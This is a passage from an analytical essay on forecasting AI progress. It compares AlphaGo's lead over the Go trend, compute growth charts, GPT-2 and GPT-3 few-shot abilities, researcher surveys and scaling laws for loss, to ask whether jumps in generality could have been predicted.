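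*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that better hardware accounted for roughly half the gain. A stone is a unit of head start equivalent to about one amateur rank, which is equal to about 230 Elo points. A player rated 230 points higher than an opponent has a 79 percent chance of winning. We can therefore convert the ratings in the AlphaGo paper into years of progress. Graphics chips (GPUs) appear separately because they run neural networks much faster than ordinary processors (CPUs).

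| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (2015) | 32 | 0 | 1929 | |
| AlphaGo, one GPU | 48 | 1 | 2181 | 1.1 years |
| AlphaGo, two GPUs | 48 | 2 | 2738 | 3.5 years |
| AlphaGo, full single machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 | 4.2 years |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 5.3 years |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 5.4 years |

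(The versions with one, two and 280 GPUs had two seconds a move instead of five, so the table slightly understates their strength.)

On this measure, AlphaGo was four or five years ahead of its trend. That is a large jump for AI, but to be a decade ahead, AlphaGo would have needed a lead of 2,300 points. Fan Hui was rated 2908, and a simple extrapolation from Crazy Stone would have put a program at that level around the start of 2020. Coulom was more pessimistic than the trend in his own field, although he may have been thinking of stronger players than Fan Hui.

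Soon after the announcement, Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, published an analysis that made the jump look smaller still. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than any earlier Go program. About 15 to 20 people had built AlphaGo, whereas most of its rivals came from individuals, pairs or university groups. Go programs had also begun to improve quickly before the announcement, as other developers adopted neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months. Brundage still thought AlphaGo was impressive, but argued that these facts should at least slightly reduce our estimate of how sudden the jump was. A year later, *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) likewise noted that AlphaGo used much more hardware and data than its predecessors.

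The ratings only partly support the argument about hardware. Moving from one machine to a cluster with 176 GPUs added just 250 points, or about a year of progress. But AlphaGo was only about a year ahead with one GPU and three and a half years ahead with two, so the size of the jump after adjusting for hardware depends heavily on one additional GPU. An equal comparison is also hard to define, because Crazy Stone had no large neural network to run on a GPU. Part of AlphaGo's advance was a design that could use GPUs to play better.

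The argument about effort seems stronger to me. A trend set by hobbyists and small academic groups is a poor guide to what a well-funded company can do, and there were public signs that such a company was interested. By 2015, DeepMind researchers had published a paper on using neural networks to judge Go moves.

Some people expected a win sooner. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage judged to be one year off. In early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage and others had said publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic.

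Yamashita's forecast is the best evidence of the three, because it was a calculation with a date and a measurable target. Bowling gave his estimate in conversation, and Brundage reported it only after AlphaGo's win, when optimistic forecasts were easier to remember. Yamashita was still partly lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, so the same calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

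A forecaster could also have tracked the neural networks themselves, which were improving quickly while still too weak to set records. Before AlphaGo, the best network that chose moves without any search won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, a decent amateur-level program, while AlphaGo's equivalent network won 85 percent. In chess, *Performance Trends in AI* noted in January 2017 that a neural-network program called Giraffe was only about as strong as the programs of the late 1990s, but called it quite possible that this approach would improve. Later that year, AlphaZero, which also used a neural network, beat Stockfish.

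Yudkowsky later made a better argument that doesn't depend on the size of the jump. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as saying that AlphaGo contained very little new technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. If so, ability can jump even when technology advances in small, steady steps. According to Issawiki's summary, the economist Robin Hanson replied that Go is a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do well at many tasks. This matters for generality because a leap in a single game is weak evidence about leaps across many tasks.

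Progress in Go looks less dramatic over the long term. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the best human players.

### The compute chart of 2018

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase. The main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, gives compute in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). AlexNet used about 0.006 petaflop/s-days and a translation system about 79. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the most, and the 300,000-fold increase implies about 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero.

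The size of a training run was a very poor guide to which line of research would lead to generality. Anyone who used this chart to guess where general AI would come from would have chosen games, but OpenAI's GPT models all use the Transformer, a network design published in June 2017 for translation. An appendix to the same post listed the Transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, among recent results that had needed little compute, which OpenAI described as interesting but not material to its analysis. AlphaGo Zero had taken roughly 20,000 times as much compute. DQN would also have been easy to miss, since it used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet.

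The chart was not a good guide to compute either. OpenAI thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) examined how long such growth could last and estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. If compute grew tenfold a year, a project that kept up with the trend would cost about $10 billion after three years unless chips became cheaper.

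The growth did stop. By later estimates, AlphaGo Zero remained the largest training run until August 2021, larger even than GPT-3. In October 2021, the largest run used about four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas a doubling every 3.4 months would have made it about 18,000 times as large. The five systems that had overtaken AlphaGo Zero by late 2021 were all language models. The trend had looked so steep in 2018 partly because it ended with DeepMind's Go systems. An earlier version of AlphaGo, from January 2017, had used 22 times as much compute as anything before it.

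### General agents from many games

In 2018, the obvious extrapolation was that methods would master more and harder games, until a single agent could learn from many games and apply its skills to new ones. The best benchmark for this was the median Atari score, on which 0 is random play and 100 percent is the score of a professional games tester. Brundage considered it one of the better measures of learning across different tasks, and it was quite predictable. In January 2017, he extended the trend and gave an 80 percent chance that the best median would be between 300 and 500 percent by the end of the year. His *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) reports that a system called Ape-X reached 434 percent. But Ape-X used a great deal of compute, and the best result with resources similar to earlier systems' was 223 percent.

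But the score measured the generality of the method, because researchers trained a fresh copy of the program on each game. The score could have kept rising for years without any network learning a second game. To learn a second game, a network needed transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do better at another. Brundage gave a 70 percent chance that 2017 would bring a really impressive result in transfer learning, but none came. He attributed this mistake to excitement about the field in 2016, and found that forecasts based on measured trends had done better than those based on enthusiasm or a few experts' opinions.

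Some earlier forecasts had predicted progress that did not come. In January 2015, Brundage expected that by 2016 DeepMind would have mastered many hard video games from around the year 2000. DeepMind instead kept working on Atari games and turned to Go.

OpenAI made the most direct attempt to train one general agent on many games. In December 2016 it released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand environments, including browser games and ordinary websites. An agent saw the screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could attempt almost anything a person does on a computer. OpenAI hoped that an agent trained in some environments would quickly master unfamiliar ones. Agents learned to play some of the games reasonably well, but no agent with that ability emerged. The environments ran in real time through a remote desktop, so an agent couldn't play millions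 of games quickly the way AlphaZero did. OpenAI abandoned Universe in 2018 in favour of a simpler collection of console games.

DeepMind came closer to a general system in May 2022 with Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Using the same weights for all 604 tasks it attempted, Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. DQN and AlphaZero had lacked this breadth. Gato acquired it by learning to predict the next item in recorded sequences, whether a word or a button press, rather than by playing. Many of the recordings came from specialised agents that had already mastered their tasks. DeepMind had converted games and robotics into a form that a language model could learn. By then, GPT-3 had been handling a wide range of written tasks for two years.

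A few people had noticed a weakness in using games as a route to general AI. *On AI and Compute*, a response to OpenAI's analysis, observed that board games are probably the ideal case for reinforcement learning, because a program can quickly play against itself. It was unclear how the approach would transfer to problems without that advantage. Brundage had already written in 2016 that progress so far was mostly in general methods for building narrow systems, and that general systems had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo. In the same analysis, he asked whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant that was highly competent with language and had learned partly from the company's enormous stores of data, a question he found difficult to answer.

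## GPT-2 and GPT-3: from one task per model to one model for many tasks

OpenAI's language models had the breadth that game-playing systems lacked. In early 2018, developers normally had to train separate models to translate, summarise and answer questions. By mid-2020, GPT-3 could attempt all three when prompted with a few lines of text, along with many tasks its developers had not prepared it for.

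### Language systems before GPT-2

For most of the 2010s, researchers built each language system around one task. To classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, they collected thousands, paid people to label them, and trained a network to reproduce the labels. A program that answered questions needed another dataset and often another network design. Radford, Wu and colleagues called such systems "narrow experts" in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's February 2019 paper on GPT-2.

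Researchers had gradually begun to reuse parts of their models across tasks. At first they reused only word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and fed these into a network designed for each task. In 2018, OpenAI's GPT-1 and Google's BERT made the whole network reusable. Developers pretrained it on a large collection of text, then fine-tuned it by continuing to train it on labelled examples of one task. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters (weights) in 12 layers. According to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success set off a "gold rush" in which developers built ever larger language models.

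With fine-tuning, researchers no longer had to design a network for each task, but they still needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They also ended up with a separate copy of the network for each task, so GPT-1, like AlphaZero, was a general method that produced narrow systems.

### Putting the task into the text

A translation program estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible French sentence given an English one. As Radford and colleagues point out, a system that does many tasks has to estimate

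p(output | input, task)

because the same English sentence calls for one output if the user wants a translation and another if the user wants a summary. Some researchers had built a separate part of the network for each task. But users can also state the task in words, and then the instruction, the input and the output are all text. A language model already estimates the probability of the next piece of text given everything before it, so it needs no extra parts.

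Consider this prompt:

```
bread = pain
window = fenêtre
cheese =
```

After two English words with their French translations, followed by "cheese", the most likely continuation is "fromage", so a good model writes that. It predicts one piece of text at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next. Its weights don't change, so it retains nothing from the two examples afterwards.

A prompt can pose almost any task that fits into text, whether or not the model can do it. If the first two lines were "bread = daerb" and "window = wodniw", the same last line would ask for "cheese" spelled backwards. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model got fewer than 1 percent of such reversals right. One likely reason is that GPT-3 receives text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, not as individual letters.

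A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A GPT-3 prompt usually had room for 10 to 100 examples.

Ordinary web pages can teach a model to do this because they contain demonstrations. Radford and colleagues found one in which a man says he hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". To predict "parfum", a model has to know a little French. More generally, if a page contains a question followed by its answer, a model that predicted the page perfectly would also answer the question perfectly. This argument doesn't establish how much real models, which are far from perfect, will learn. Radford and colleagues called it their "speculation" that a large enough model would begin to learn the tasks.

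### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 8 million web pages. OpenAI found these pages by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had rated well. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 without any training on the test's 127,000 examples. Three of the four comparison systems did no better, though they had trained on those examples.

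GPT-3, from May 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2. OpenAI made the network 117 times larger, with 175 billion parameters, and trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning*, an average American child hears about 6 million words a year. At that rate, a child would need about 35,000 years to hear as much text as GPT-3 was trained on.

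| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | over 90 |
| Questions people typed into Google (Natural Questions) | 4 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

The results were uneven. GPT-3 correctly answered 71 percent of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, more than a fine-tuned system that could look up documents. But it did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, it scored 71.8, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT and well below the best fine-tuned system, which scored 89.0.

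Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen in training. In one, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8 percent of the time with only an instruction, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with many. The examples evidently provided much of the improvement that used to require fine-tuning.

Skill at arithmetic improved more abruptly with size. A version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10 percent of the time. The full GPT-3 solved all the two-digit additions, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about 25 percent of four-digit ones. It had probably not memorised the answers, because a search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such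 as failing to carry a 1, which a memorised table would not produce.

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 comes closer to a jump in generality than anything in the game-playing period, because a single model improved at translation, trivia, arithmetic and made-up puzzles. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the ability to do new tasks from few or no examples as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. But this ability developed gradually as the models grew. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily from the smallest version of GPT-3 to the largest, and it rose fastest when the prompt included a few examples.

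### Compression, reviews and a decathlon

The oldest argument for this approach comes from data compression. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing text well requires understanding it. An ideal compressor that gives probability p to the next piece of text needs

−log₂ p bits

to store it. A word with probability one half costs one bit, and a word with probability one in a thousand costs about ten. Any knowledge that makes the next word less surprising, whether of grammar or of geography, therefore makes the file smaller. Pretraining loss is the same quantity in different units.

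GPT-2 later reached 0.93 bits per byte on that extract, compared with 0.99 for the best earlier language model, even though OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from its training text. GPT-2 could not have won the prize, because the rules count the size of the decompression program and the model takes up several gigabytes.

Hutter had picked the right training goal more than a decade early. But his argument included no date and no estimate of how far a model would have to compress text before it could translate or add. For years, the prize-winning entries were carefully engineered compression programs with no other use. Anyone who treated each new record as a sign of approaching general AI would have been repeatedly wrong.

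A more specific clue came in April 2017, in OpenAI's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that one unit tracked whether a review was favourable, even though nobody had labelled any reviews for it. With this "sentiment neuron", the system set records on two collections of film and product reviews, but it had no noticeable advantage over similar methods on two other tests, which involved telling opinion from fact and judging attitudes in other kinds of text.

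By learning to predict text, the network had picked up a skill it wasn't explicitly trained for, but the skill hardly extended beyond text like its training data. A cautious reader in 2017 could reasonably have concluded from this result that the method was useful mainly for reviews. Radford, who led both this work and GPT-2, was more optimistic and trained GPT-2 on text as varied as possible.

decaNLP, published eight months before GPT-2, was the closest precursor in form. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) rewrote ten tasks, including translation and summarisation, as questions about a text. A single network learned all ten without any parts specific to one task, and could sort text into some categories it had not trained on.

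But McCann and colleagues still relied on labelled data for every task. Radford and colleagues doubted that this approach could go much further. Learning systems typically need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, and when a system is learning how to handle new tasks, each dataset counts as roughly one example. The two most ambitious projects had used 10 and 17 datasets. GPT-2 kept decaNLP's idea of stating the task in words but replaced the labelled datasets with web pages.

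All three signals were public, and together they come close to describing GPT-2. But they also pointed to better compression programs, models that were good at one kind of text, or ever larger collections of labelled tasks. OpenAI combined the useful parts, which are much easier to identify in hindsight.

### Could the scores have been predicted?

Radford and colleagues published results for all four sizes of GPT-2, so we can check what someone in February 2019 could have calculated for a model of GPT-3's size. The estimates below extend a straight line through the results of the largest two or three versions. We plot either the logarithm of perplexity on Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text, or the log-odds of success on LAMBADA against the logarithm of the number of parameters.

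| Parameters | Penn Treebank perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 65.9 | 46.0% |
| 345 million | 47.3 | 55.5% |
| 762 million | 40.3 | 60.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.8 | 63.2% |
| 175 billion, estimate | 15 to 16 | 81 to 83% |
| 175 billion, GPT-3 zero-shot | 20.5 | 76.2% |

The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different text and OpenAI scored LAMBADA slightly differently each time. Still, the simple estimates are fairly close, and GPT-3 did slightly worse than they imply. Its zero-shot scores were not surprising for a model of its size. But nothing in the table would have suggested that a few examples in the prompt would raise LAMBADA accuracy to 86 percent.

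GPT-3's size was harder to foresee. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, from February 2020, had 17 billion parameters, about 11 times as many as GPT-2 a year earlier. At that pace, the largest model in May 2020 would have had about 31 billion. GPT-3 was ahead of that trend by a modest eight months or so, and ahead of the faster trend that starts with GPT-1 by about six. Still, the tenfold increase over Turing-NLG in three months looked dramatic.

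Some researchers thought that increasing model size was already bringing smaller gains. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) observed that GPT-2, Turing-NLG and an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored within a few points of one another on LAMBADA. In April 2020, a month before GPT-3 appeared, they wrote that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quote this passage.

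In a revised version that November, Bisk and colleagues acknowledged GPT-3's gain of 8 points but maintained that the benefit of each increase in model size was quickly shrinking. The benefit had actually grown, since going from 1.5 to 17 billion parameters had added about 5 points and the next tenfold increase added 8, or 18 with examples in the prompt.

Their broader argument doesn't depend on LAMBADA. They hold that words get their meaning from the physical and social world, so a model that only reads will lack something, such as a sense of whether a car will fit into a small parking space. GPT-3 did not settle whether they were right about meaning, but their view led them to a forecast about scores that failed almost at once.

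### Compute did not mark the change

A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters × pieces of text

because the network does about two operations per parameter to process each piece and about four more to learn from it. For GPT-3, that gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by a pseudonymous writer on AI, compares this with an estimate of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero, about half as much, although later estimates put AlphaGo Zero ahead.

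On either estimate for AlphaGo Zero, its training run and GPT-3's used roughly similar amounts of compute, and GPT-2 needed far less. A model of GPT-2's size would take only about 31 petaflop/s-days to process as much text as GPT-3 did, around a sixtieth of the lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Someone watching for compute to pass a threshold would have flagged AlphaGo Zero and missed GPT-2.

Compute was informative only after OpenAI had found the right method. Within the GPT series, a hundredfold increase brought a large gain in breadth.

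Gwern gives more credit to compute forecasts made decades earlier by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others. They extrapolated the falling price of computing and expected the first systems somewhat below human level to become feasible in the 2020s. That was a good guess about timing, but like other compute trends, it gave no reason to expect language models rather than robots.

### What AI researchers expected

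*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. Each respondent forecast a few randomly chosen milestones from a list of 32, giving either the years by which a milestone would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to have been reached, or the probability that it would be reached within 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

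In the 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander judged which milestones AI had reached. The table compares those judgements with the median forecasts that Grace and colleagues published.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
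| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 |
| Win at poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II | 2022 | not by 2023 |

Most of the language milestones came early, while several in games and robotics came late. Translation was an exception, since Alexander did not think AI could yet match a fluent amateur in most languages. Using slightly different medians, he counted six early milestones and six late ones, and at first found the forecasts' accuracy "mind-boggling".

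That judgement is too generous for a forecast of generality, because none of the 32 milestones described a single system that could do many different things. Grace and colleagues called the milestones "narrow". The milestone closest to a general system was playing a randomly chosen computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of practice, which respondents expected in about 12 years. Respondents could have predicted every language milestone correctly and still imagined a separate program for each. In answer to the survey's broadest question, they gave a combined estimate of 45 years until machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but a large collection of specialised machines would have counted.

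The individual dates are also less reliable than they look. The published median for beating professional testers at all Atari games was about 2025. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) combined the same 2016 answers by a different method in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* and got late 2033. They also judged that DeepMind had reached this milestone in March 2020, whereas Alexander thought that nobody had reached it by 2023. Alexander later suspected that many respondents had just named a time that sounded far enough away. The forecasts from a repeat of the survey in 2022 were much worse.

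A 2018 survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), did distinguish narrow systems from a "broadly capable" one, meaning a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of tasks. It collected 164 complete responses at three conferences. The median respondent gave even odds that, within 25 years, narrow systems would together be able to do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid to do. For one broadly capable system, the figure was 32.5 years.

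Respondents could also forecast when narrow systems would manage 50 percent of human tasks, but the survey had no such question about a broad system. According to a footnote in the paper, the researchers did not envision a broad system that could do only half of human tasks. GPT-3 was much closer to such a system than to anything on the questionnaire, since it attempted a great many tasks and did most of them well below a professional level. Respondents also gave a probability of more than 75 percent that the compute trend in OpenAI's 2018 chart would continue for ten years, but the trend had broken by 2021.

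Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey mainly in September and October 2019, a few months after GPT-2. Their 296 respondents expected 13 of 18 milestones to arrive earlier than researchers had predicted in 2016. The forecast for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, which may reflect recent progress in language models. The forecast for human-level AI barely changed, from 2058 to 2060, even though the new definition was easier to meet. It required AI to do better than the median worker at over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, rather than beat people at everything. Researchers had evidently noticed the progress in language, but they did not take it as a sign that general AI was closer.

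### Who saw it coming?

OpenAI came closest to foreseeing this jump. The GPT-2 paper, published 15 months before GPT-3, reported that performance rose steadily with model size across several tasks, and described the approach as a promising path towards systems that learn tasks from naturally occurring examples. In January 2020 the company published scaling laws for loss. Neither publication predicted that a larger model would learn new tasks from a few examples. Brown and colleagues proposed this in the GPT-3 paper, but alongside the results, so it can't count as a forecast.

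Gwern is often associated with predicting GPT-3 but admits it was a surprise. Gwern had expected the next model to have closer to 100 billion parameters, and thought results from Turing-NLG and similar systems showed the scaling curves beginning to flatten. *The Scaling Hypothesis* came after GPT-3, so it is better evidence of what people could learn from the model than of what they knew beforehand.

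The hypothesis is that general intelligence comes mostly from simple networks and learning methods, given enough compute and varied enough data. Gwern illustrates this with addition. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method for adding would take up, so at first it does better by memorising. But it could not memorise all the sums in a collection of text as large as the internet. With enough examples, a general method takes less space than memorising, and the network may switch to it quite suddenly. Gwern thinks the ability to learn from examples in a prompt arose in the same way. This would explain why GPT-3 could add and GPT-2 could not, but nobody in 2019 could have used it to work out how large a model had to be for this to happen.

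The paper made little impression at first. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that OpenAI posted it on 28 May 2020 without publicity, and that the common view was that the company had wasted a huge amount of computing for moderate gains on benchmarks. One response was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Opinion changed once outsiders could try the model. By Gwern's account, researchers were explaining half a year later that the result had been obvious all along, as we would expect from Fischhoff's experiments. Gwern had taken a side in this argument and may exaggerate the reversal. But *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, also records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

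The early critics had some reason to be unimpressed, because the standard tests showed little more than moderate progress. Gwern remarks that no score on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA would lead anyone to expect a model that could write jokes and mostly working JavaScript tutorials. The few-shot results were the only hint of these abilities, and only for readers who already thought few-shot learning mattered.

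### The argument over GPT-3 and the trend

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued online about whether AI progress is gradual. Christiano thought GPT-3 fit a gradual picture much better than it fit Yudkowsky's. One participant on Christiano's side had plotted progress on Penn Treebank and estimated that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend. That is a real jump, but smaller than AlphaGo's lead of four or five years.

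Gwern replied that perplexity was the wrong thing to measure, because it didn't show whether a model could write programs or learn from a prompt. Gwern asked the others to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 that GPT-2's abilities would appear at about 1.5 billion parameters, and few-shot learning after roughly another tenfold increase. Nobody could, and the participant with the chart answered that this would have been a far more specific prediction than one about the general level of performance.

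Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern that what matters about an AI system is a series of milestones, such as becoming useful without retraining, and that no smooth curve shows where they lie. He added that people might look back on even a catastrophe and find a steady trend underlying it.

Christiano replied that he could make predictions about revenue, jobs or any benchmark the other side chose. If they expected important jumps, they should name one in advance and bet on it. Another participant found it a little suspicious that the quantities that jumped always seemed to be hard to measure. Moreover, gradualists' failure to predict few-shot learning would count against them only if they had predicted that it would not happen, and apparently none of them had.

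Arithmetic is the best counterexample to the complaint about measurement, since the answers are easy to check. But OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so even a skill that improved smoothly over that range would have looked sudden. The improvement is no less surprising in practice, because when developers increase size tenfold at a time, ability can go from almost none to a great deal in a single release.

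The evidence on test scores favours Christiano's side. The different-sized GPT-2 models alone were enough to estimate GPT-3's zero-shot results, and people who trusted the trend in April 2020 made better predictions than those who expected it to break. Gwern and Yudkowsky have the better case on generality, because nothing in the trend indicated that a prompt could replace a training set, though their own approach did not predict this either.

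One participant suggested that predicting a model's abilities from its size was probably too hard, since the skill would be very valuable and yet nobody seemed to have published such predictions. OpenAI may be a partial exception. By Gwern's estimate, it spent about $5 million on training GPT-3, betting that a much larger model would be able to do more, though it had not said in advance what the new abilities would be.

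## Why predictable loss did not give predictable abilities

By the time OpenAI announced GPT-3, its researchers had published a formula for how well a model of that size should predict text, but they had no formula for what it would be able to do. Researchers have since narrowed this gap, but they haven't closed it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed results on 46 tasks and found that scores rose predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on 12 popular benchmarks with an average error of 2 percentage points, but its largest models used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the ones it extrapolated from. It also left out results that were barely better than chance.

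### The scaling law for loss

A scaling law for loss usually has the form

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

Here L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C, and L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute. Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because it couldn't be sure whether a letter will begin "Dear Anna" or "Dear Tom". The other term is the avoidable loss. The constant a sets its size, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

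To fit the law, researchers train several small models, measure their losses, and look for the values of L∞, a and b that best reproduce them. In an invented example with three runs, where the smallest run uses one unit of compute, the results might be:

| Compute | Loss | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | |
| 10 | 3.10 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 0.42 |

The second drop is 0.7 times the first. If every further tenfold increase in compute also brings 0.7 times the previous drop, the drops will add up to 0.60 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 2.00, and the loss will level off at 3.70 − 2.00 = 1.70, which is L∞. The avoidable part of the first run's loss gives a = 2.00, and b is about 0.155, because 10^(−0.155) is 0.7. For a model with a million units of compute, 10,000 times as much as the largest run, the law predicts a loss of 1.70 + 2.00 × 0.7⁶, or about 1.94.

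Small errors grow over such a distance. If the third run had come out at 2.69 instead of 2.68, the same calculation would give 2.00 for the large model, so an error of 0.01 would have grown to about 0.06. Real fits use many more runs, but the small models are hard to train well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried different training settings at each size, such as how strongly each mistake changes the weights. They could see no scaling law with four combinations of settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

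### Who published it first, and what changed

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, provided the first broad evidence. The researchers trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of their data, using about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields the error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data reduced it by the same percentage. The exponents ranged from −0.35, where halving the error takes about 7 times as much data, to −0.07, where it takes about 20,000 times as much. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

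These curves did not help in choosing between routes to general AI, because image classifiers improved just as smoothly as language models. They also described only the effect of data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that Hestness and colleagues had given no way to predict how well a particular model would do. It introduced a formula with one term for model size and one for data, and most later work uses formulas of this kind.

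In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published OpenAI's results for language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. With compute in petaflop/s-days, and divided in the best way between model size and data, they found

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76. The formula has no term for a minimum loss (L∞), although Kaplan and colleagues recognised that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. They saw no sign of levelling off in their largest models. This was good public evidence against the view, still common that spring, that making language models larger would soon stop improving them. Loss on books and Wikipedia also fell roughly in step with loss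 on the kind of web pages the models had trained on, so the improvement was not limited to one kind of text.

Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to spend compute needed correcting. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to check this, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. DeepMind tested this conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, over 7 points more than Gopher.

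Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on between one and two, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues attribute the earlier mistake to choices that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that copying those choices reproduces the old result. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Epoch AI later reported errors in one of DeepMind's three estimates, but the main recommendation has held up.

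A scaling law therefore describes one way of training a model, and a better way can reach a lower loss with the same compute. Anyone who relied on the 2020 law would have underestimated how well a model trained with a given amount of compute could perform two years later.

### What an average leaves out

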